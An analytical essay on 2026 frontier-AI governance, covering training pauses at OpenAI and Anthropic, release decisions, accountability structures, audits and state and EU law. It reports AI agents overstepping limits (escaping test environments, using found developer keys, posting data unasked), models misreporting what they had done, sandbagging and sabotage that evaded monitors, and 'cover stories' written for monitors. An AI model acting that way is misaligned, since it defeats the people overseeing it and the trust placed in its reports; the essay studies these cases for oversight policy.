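Anthropic first said that it did not need such a pause. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the company's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for one. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that, after Claude models gained access to outside systems in tests, it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Judging by the dates, this pause was probably under way when the company made its earlier statement.

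Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models until the testers agreed to stricter practices. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it announced the pause, and limited Mythos to approved partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Gizmodo accused the companies of paying lip service to a slowdown while they continued to train and deploy new models. That seems too harsh, since both companies did stop some valuable work, but neither stopped selling, and customers would hardly have noticed a difference.

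### OpenAI stops again

On 25 September, OpenAI said it had paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to.

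A month later, Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the pause to a research model that had exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. Until then, most readers would have assumed that the incidents above were the cause. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, but training had resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The pause would therefore have started around 20 September, several days before the public heard of it.

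The stop covered internal use as well as training. By the time both restarted, OpenAI had barred internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This was better than simply waiting, because OpenAI removed the route the model had used.

OpenAI's August announcement included a rule for stopping a single run. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The announcement set no similar trigger for stopping all frontier training, so the September pause seems to have depended on somebody's judgement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already complained that the first round of pauses was ad hoc and called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead (Nolan,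 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

### Astra is released, and its successor is not

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after warning that it might be Critical. The model went first to selected organisations, then to paying customers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that only a small group of trusted testers received its strongest cyber abilities. The framework therefore delayed the release, but by less than a month, and OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough.

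The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also states that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It controlled its written reasoning better and was less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed.

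The second finding makes the first harder to interpret, because a model can receive fewer flags by behaving better or by revealing less. OpenAI's other tests of whether Astra respects security limits suggest that it behaves better, and the evasions came mostly from tests in which it was asked to evade. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all tool use by outside customers. On this evidence, an executive could reasonably have approved the release or asked for more time.

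On 28 September, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers found in internal testing that the model was not always honest about what it had or had not done. They also found that it would go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

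The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In both cases the problem was the model's character, not a dangerous skill such as hacking. In 2025 OpenAI had no test for the problem and overrode its testers' doubts. In 2026 it had tests for honesty and for staying within instructions, and it gave up a more capable product because of the results. Dishonesty is not one of the three abilities OpenAI's framework tracks, so the closest thing to a written rule was the promise the company made after the flattery episode.

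The cost was real but limited, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. It also said it would focus on making later models safer. By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra. Beaumont (2026) notes in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. OpenAI may have welcomed the chance to look careful, but that doesn't mean it invented the faults.

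Researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to sell it. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight so that such decisions would not depend on a company's voluntary process.

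### Models that may never be released

By late November, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees doubted whether their companies could safely release their best models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

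The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. Mills does not name the sources, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen sources is a large number, and OpenAI's published results for Astra are consistent with what they said about monitoring.

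One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Six days later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Amodei announced the pause in an essay and wanted safety and security to keep up with development. No single incident seems to have triggered the pause, and no threshold in the company's policy required it.

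The cost will depend on how long the pause lasts. Anthropic can still sell the models it has released, and its own researchers can use new ones after 14 days. A one-month pause might cost it very little. During a six-month pause, customers could move to a competitor with a better public model, though Anthropic could still use its private models for research. Delaying its next training run until January is probably the more demanding decision, because it slows the company's progress as well as its sales.

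### How much can these cases prove?

The table shows how rarely a rule written in advance decided the outcome.

| Case | What happened | Who decided | Published rule that required it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Released, then withdrawn from the third day | OpenAI | None known |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Partners only | Anthropic | None known |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Switched off for all customers | US government | A legal order |
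| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Two weeks' pause, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Only for the work on Astra |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, August 2026 | Several weeks' pause, longer for some | Anthropic | None known |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | 11 days' pause | OpenAI | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released | OpenAI | None known |
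| Anthropic's new frontier models, November 2026 | General release paused | Anthropic | None known |

The companies stopped more often than their rules required, which could be seen as good news, but it also means that the rules are a poor guide to what the companies will do next. OpenAI's slowdown on Astra is the one clear case of a company's own threshold forcing a stop, and it ended in a release within four weeks.

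Outsiders can't judge the gates by counting stops, because they don't know how many models or training runs should have been stopped. Seven stops would mean the gates are fairly good if ten were warranted, but nearly useless if a hundred were. People noticed the GPT-4o failure because millions used the model, but a similar failure in an internal model could go unnoticed for years. Even the company may miss a failure, as Anthropic did when it approved Opus 4.6 without having found the incident in its own records.

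The companies also supply most of the explanations for their pauses. Liu reports that some online commentators suspected OpenAI's August pause was a marketing exercise or a cover for a training run that had gone badly. There is no direct evidence for either suspicion, but outsiders would see much the same announcement whether the motive was safety, marketing or a bad training run. The confusion over September's pause shows how easily people can get the wrong idea about a pause from a company's first statement.

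Commercial incentives could also distort the evidence in either direction. Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public during the summer. A pause might worry investors who wanted faster growth or reassure those who feared a disaster. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions reports that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about danger, while another investor told Axios that the warnings were credible.

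The companies' losses are better evidence than their statements. They lost weeks of training, about two months of general sales of a model, and one finished product. A company that cared only about speed would probably have avoided some of these significant losses. But no company clearly lost its lead over a competitor because of a completed pause, and in February Anthropic removed the promise that could have led to that.

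Better evidence would have to include the models that passed the gates. A company could record every decision at its gates, with the test results and any objections from staff, and let an outsider examine a random sample. Anthropic has agreed to something similar for its July incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and covers an investigation into what went wrong in testing, not Anthropic's release decisions.

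## Who answers for a release decision?

In most of these cases, the company's executives chose to stop, though no published rule forced them to. Outsiders who have to rely on them next time need to know who the executives are, who can question them, and what happens if they decide badly.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify a decision. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. At a release gate, the actor is whoever approves the model. The forum might be a board of directors, an outside auditor, a regulator or the public.

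### What accountability needs

A company has to name one person who decides whether to release a model. Suppose a committee of nine discusses the test results and lets a release go ahead. If the model then causes serious harm, each member can truthfully say the other eight raised no objection, and the testers can say they only supplied the figures. A single named executive has neither excuse, and she has more reason to read the results because she knows people will ask her about them.

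The person responsible for a release decision should write down her reasons before she makes it. After an accident, everyone knows which warning mattered, so she can claim that nobody could have foreseen it, while her critics say it was obvious. A record from the time would settle much of that argument, especially if it includes the doubts she set aside. Testers felt that something was off about the flattering version of GPT-4o, but the public knows this only because OpenAI chose to say so afterwards.

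Someone other than the decision-maker has to review the decision and have access to the evidence itself. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can check its reasoning but can't tell what it leaves out. For example, only someone searching the transcripts could have found an incident missing from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Someone must also have the power to block a release. If a reviewer can only write a memo, the company can ignore it and release the model on schedule. The person with that power need not be the reviewer, but they should lose little from a delay and should hear the reviewer's objections before the release.

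Staff need a protected way to report that the company is breaking its rules, since the people who know about a skipped test often work for the person who skipped it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If staff can raise such warnings only with the executives who want the release, the warnings may not reach anyone else.

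Fear of losing money can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take shares that departing staff had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported on them.

Finally, ignoring the rules must have a consequence. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months. The company reasonably argued that rushing makes tests worse, and few companies would have admitted to such a small lapse. But if a missed deadline only ever leads to a longer one, staff will stop taking deadlines seriously. The consequence doesn't have to be a punishment. A company could hold its next release until it has fixed the problem,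 or take approval powers away from someone who bypassed a test.

### Anthropic's deciders and overseers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer, a member of staff, puts the policy into practice, which includes approving development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, and making sure the work has enough resources.

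The officer also proposes changes to the policy and interprets its unclear parts, so one person has a large say in both what the rules are and how they are applied. When Jared Kaplan took the post in October 2024, he was also Anthropic's chief science officer. Someone in both jobs would understand the models well, but might have to stop work they had helped lead.

The reasons for a decision go into a risk report. In-house experts draft it, and other staff look for weaknesses in its methods and evidence. The chief executive and the officer receive the report and this criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

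They must then promptly share their decision, the report and the criticism with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and who elect some of its directors. The board and the trustees can therefore see what staff objected to, but usually only after the decision.

Anthropic may compare its own model with competitors' models to show that it adds little risk. The board and the Trust must both approve a report in advance only if this comparison plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead.

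That is a sensible place for a veto, because any company can use the argument as long as one competitor is careless. However, the executives oversee the report, so they could try to avoid a vote by making the argument look less important, emphasising the safeguards and mentioning competitors only briefly.

The Trust gained further powers on 29 April 2026, with version 3.2. It can now request an outside review of any risk report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, so its executives can't choose a friendly one on their own. The company must also brief the Trust regularly.

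The policy still gives the Trust no power to block a release, except in the case of comparisons with competitors. The Trust could elect different directors, but that would probably take much longer than releasing a model. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent, so it could also remove the Trust's veto.

### When outsiders must review Anthropic's reports

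Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report whenever the Trust requests one. Otherwise, a review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions.

The reasoning seems to be that anyone can review a report that Anthropic publishes nearly in full, which is only partly true. The public can check the report's argument but can't see the logs behind it, and even the official reviewers may not see them. Anthropic promises these reviewers the report, with only legally necessary redactions, and expects to spend some time answering their questions, but it does not promise access to its records or models.

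Anthropic has reportedly said that it meets the acceleration part of the threshold, so the first condition probably holds for its newest models. If it does, the next report would need a review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the chief executive, the officer, the board or the Trust judges that the company has removed too much from the public version.

The review also comes late. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could appear 37 days after the board saw the report, and the executives will normally have decided by then. A new model that waited 14 days before working on its successors could have been doing that work for weeks. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require it.

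Under the conflict-of-interest rules, the reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be related to, live with or be in a romantic relationship with anyone at the company.

Anthropic also wants to avoid reviewers whose success depends "entirely" on working with it and similar companies. A firm that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would pass that test as written but might still hesitate to publish a harsh review. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and they judge whether Anthropic's redactions were fair.

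About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could find that every report was on time and reached the right people even if the reports' conclusions were wrong.

### What Anthropic's staff can do

Anthropic also relies on its employees as a check. At least 200 of them must receive the full risk report. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it. The company now gives most of them a version with minimal redactions, because it wants to limit some very sensitive information to a smaller group. Two hundred readers are still enough to make a misleading report risky if some of them know the work it describes and feel free to object.

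Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own name. They can choose among several recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and give the board quarterly updates on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If a substantiated breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may also tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

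The Responsible Scaling Policy requires complaints about the officer's conduct to go to at least one board member. It has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, who makes the same decisions. An executive who doesn't report to the officer may well report to the chief executive, so extending the rule to cover both would be an easy improvement.

Anthropic also says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. As for consequences, it promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" but doesn't say what would happen to an executive who approved a release against the rules.

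### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, which the board can reverse.

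OpenAI's leadership can approve a release without the advisory group, and OpenAI states in the framework that the group has no power to "filibuster". This prevents a few advisers from blocking a decision forever, but it also lets an executive overrule the people who know the evidence best. OpenAI documents the group's recommendations and lets employees request a summary. A written objection from the group would at least make it harder for the leadership to claim later that nobody had warned them.

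The board committee is therefore the main check. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model was within the company's own thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sat on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the business. On paper, the committee has clearer power to block a release than Anthropic's Trust does.

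However, the committee cannot act on a warning that executives dismiss and nobody passes on. OpenAI lets staff raise concerns about breaches of the framework and promises to investigate them. It would be safer to send every objection from the advisory group to the committee automatically, before the leadership decides, so that no executive has to choose whether to pass it on.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the approval of safety plans to appropriate governance bodies and gave three internal councils as examples. It did not specify which council would decide on a particular model, or which person would have to explain the decision if it went wrong.

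### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Someone reviewing a finished report depends on what the company thought to include. An embedded evaluator can read the failed tests, talk to the engineers who ran them, and notice that nobody has searched a particular set of records. An evaluator who is present before a release can also give the executive an outside opinion while there is still time to change the decision.

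METR's two investigations at Anthropic, into the pace of its research and into the July incidents, come close to this. Preparing for outside review can itself be useful. Anthropic's staff came across the missed transcripts while gathering material for METR. But METR did not have unrestricted access in its study of research pace, and it has no say in whether a model is released.

METR published a review in October 2026 that found gaps in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

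Working inside a company can also make evaluators less critical. Some American bank examiners, for example, work full-time inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

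An AI evaluator who spends months with a friendly team and needs its goodwill to get the next set of logs could easily lose their independence. Companies could reduce this risk by rotating evaluators, setting the terms of their access in advance, and letting them publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The document has two pages, including a page of signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to "four layers of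 controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
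- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This structure is reasonable because it covers training as well as release, which matters for models that help build their successors. It also gives the auditor a route to the board that doesn't depend on the chief executive. The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

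The main weakness is that the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If the company designs a monitor to examine one agent session in a hundred, and the monitor does that, the control is operating as intended even though nobody looks at the other 99. An auditor with a broader task would also ask whether the design was good enough.

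The Accord gives the auditor no power to stop a release, and companies don't have to wait for the audit before releasing a model. A board committee responsible for making sure problems are fixed could insist on a delay, but a board could already do that without the Accord. The Accord also sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the pact only "a start".

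The signed text also had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the government's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, they promised to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will implement the internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

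Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the dates is also awkward, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. If the committee meets on 31 January, it can confirm that the standards exist, but it will have little evidence of whether they work. Adding dates for the first audit report and the board's response to it would be more useful than bringing the existing dates forward.

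### Can someone answer for a decision they can't check?

All of these arrangements depend on the person who approves a model being able to judge it, which can be unrealistic. In Anthropic's search for unauthorised access, Claude reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts. An executive who read one a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 77 years to read them all. She has to rely on summaries, many of them written by AI systems, and her approval may add very little to them.

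In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working with a complex automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes. She argues that automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand, and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

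A company could create a moral crumple zone at a release gate by naming a middle manager as "release owner", with a day to read the file and no realistic chance of refusing the release. If the model then caused harm, the company could give investigators the manager's name. This would satisfy a requirement for a named decider, even though the manager controlled almost nothing. The chief executive, by contrast, sets the schedule and the safety budget and can delay the release. The named decider should be someone with that kind of control.

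Even someone with time and authority may trust automated advice too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments to watch. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it.

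Expertise gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were correct 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

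The radiologists made quick, repeated judgements, while a release decision may take weeks and involve many advisers, so the percentages don't apply to release decisions. But the radiologists could at least see the images themselves, whereas an executive with an AI-written summary often can't see the evidence behind it.

People seem to resist automated advice better when they know they will have to justify themselves. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer mistakes from relying on automated advice when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same effect. So an executive whose board asks only whether the model was released on time may check the evidence no more carefully than one nobody questions.

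A company could also test its release approvers by having testers prepare realistic files for imaginary models and hide a serious fault in some of the files. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight can make a flawed system look legitimate, and that agencies should show that the oversight works before they rely on it.

Even a few such exercises would be informative. An approver who normally catches 80% of faults would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time, so someone who missed all three would probably not be a real check. Catching all three would be weaker evidence, since a person who catches only half of faults would do so one time in eight.

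The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a broader objection in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), arguing that nobody can fairly be blamed for a learning machine's actions if its makers and operators can't predict or control them. If that applies to frontier models, naming a person who decides on releases is mostly symbolic.

The usual argument is that an executive can answer for her choice to release a model when she knows she can't predict everything it will do. She can also answer for the process, such as whether the testers had enough time and whether she heard from the people who disagreed, and for the limits she set, such as releasing the model to two hundred customers instead of everyone, with a working way to withdraw it. None of this requires her to understand each of the model's weights.

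A British banking case shows how this can work. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many of them unable to use their accounts. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, could not have checked all the software himself. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined him £81,620 for his oversight of the system's supplier rather than for the faults in the code. He had relied on assurances he should have questioned, and had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB managed the supplier properly, including by getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

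An executive who relies on a safety case that AI helped to write should know which results the case depends on, who reproduced them without using the model under review, and what the strongest internal objection was. If nobody reproduced them, she can still approve the model, but she should have to record that she did so without an independent check.

If this standard makes the executive answerable only for the process, she could follow every step, approve a dangerous model and say that she did everything required of her. To prevent this, she could also record a forecast before each release, such as a 1% chance of a serious incident within three months. If she gave that figure for 20 releases and three of them had serious incidents within that time, her forecasts would almost certainly have been too low, because bad luck alone would produce three or more incidents only about one time in a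 thousand. The board could then stop relying on her judgement.

Forecasts of this kind work for harms common enough to count. Nobody can build a track record of forecasting permanent loss of control over AI, so for that risk the board would have to judge the executive's reasons directly, before the model goes into use.

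## What can governments demand or block?

Boards and auditors can question a release decision only if the company gives them that role, which it can usually take away. A government can demand evidence that the company would rather keep private and punish executives who ignore an order.

Laws on frontier models use three kinds of rule. A disclosure rule makes a company publish how it manages risk and what it found. An assessment rule makes the company test a model or document the model's risks before release. A permission rule forbids release until an official approves it.

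Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the chief executive wants to sell it anyway. Under a disclosure rule, she can sell it if she publishes the result. Under an assessment rule, she must also have completed the required assessment and be able to defend her view that the risk is acceptable. Under a permission rule, she must convince someone outside the company. Governments can also combine disclosure or assessment with an emergency power, so that companies can release models without permission unless an official steps in.

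### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, developers must also publish a report before they release or modify a frontier model, and the report must include the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

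The state can't block a release under this law, but it can penalise a company that breaks its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. However, a company can loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI reportedly took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 20 minutes.

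SB 53 places only light requirements on internal deployment. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. A new model could therefore complete a 14-day wait and then work on its successor for about eleven weeks before California received a summary that covered it.

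New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and lawmakers then agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to California's and dropped the ban. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

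Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these laws with a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the deaths, injuries or damage would come from a single incident. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped with a hundred separate attacks, each killing one person, might not meet it.

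### Assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess their most powerful general-purpose models and reduce any "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. They promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and to continue development, release or use only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable.

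The company decides that itself and doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval. But the Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict its access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $800 million at its second-quarter revenue rate, or 11 days' revenue. A fine that size is a much stronger reason to comply than California's penalty.

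The American and European laws also share a weakness in their reliance on compute thresholds, which become outdated as training becomes more efficient. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. The European rule is easier to keep up to date because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

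### How OpenAI turns the law into a release process

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, combines the company's Californian and European duties in one procedure. It covers models that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas the company's separate Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The newer document also adds harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence an election, and a broad category called loss of control, which includes self-improvement.

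Before deployment, OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a higher risk tier, much as it does under the Preparedness Framework. It then estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, allows a safety margin, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI must add safeguards before deploying the model. If it is, OpenAI must write down why, along with foreseeable conditions that would undermine the reasoning.

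That last requirement helps later reviewers know what to watch for. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much remaining risk is acceptable or which tier would rule out a release. Even Tier 3 for loss of control doesn't automatically block deployment, although at that tier a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. An official could confirm that OpenAI followed every step and still find little basis in the document for disputing the company's conclusion.

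The tier descriptions also leave room for judgement. A Tier 1 model may subtly underperform when told to, while a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" across many kinds of test. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers asked it to, so two careful people could place it in different tiers. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

For its most capable models, OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update its report. It must also update the report if, for example, further training undermines the case for accepting the risk. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Such plans can fall through, as OpenAI's plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra did.

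The procedure applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. That wording closely follows California's law. It seems to leave out an internal model that obeys every instruction and greatly speeds up the research behind its successor. In Europe, the responsible company is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee systemic risk. This gives the Commission someone within its jurisdiction, though directors in Ireland may have little influence over a training run in the United States.

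### Do rules on releases reach models still in testing?

The European Commission may soon have to decide what it can demand or block. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests, both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

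On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies' best defence is an exemption in the AI Act for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The models were being tested when they got out, so some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did enter real companies' systems. But that exclusion seems meant for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for these agents to leave.

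The Commission could reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, weeks before the model's release. Even if the exemption covers the test, it is hard to see why it would cover the risk assessment for the model that went on sale.

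If the Commission relies on that argument, the rules will cover only models that a company eventually sells. They probably won't cover an internal model that builds its successor but never goes on the market. The preamble to the Act also suggests this, since it excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights.

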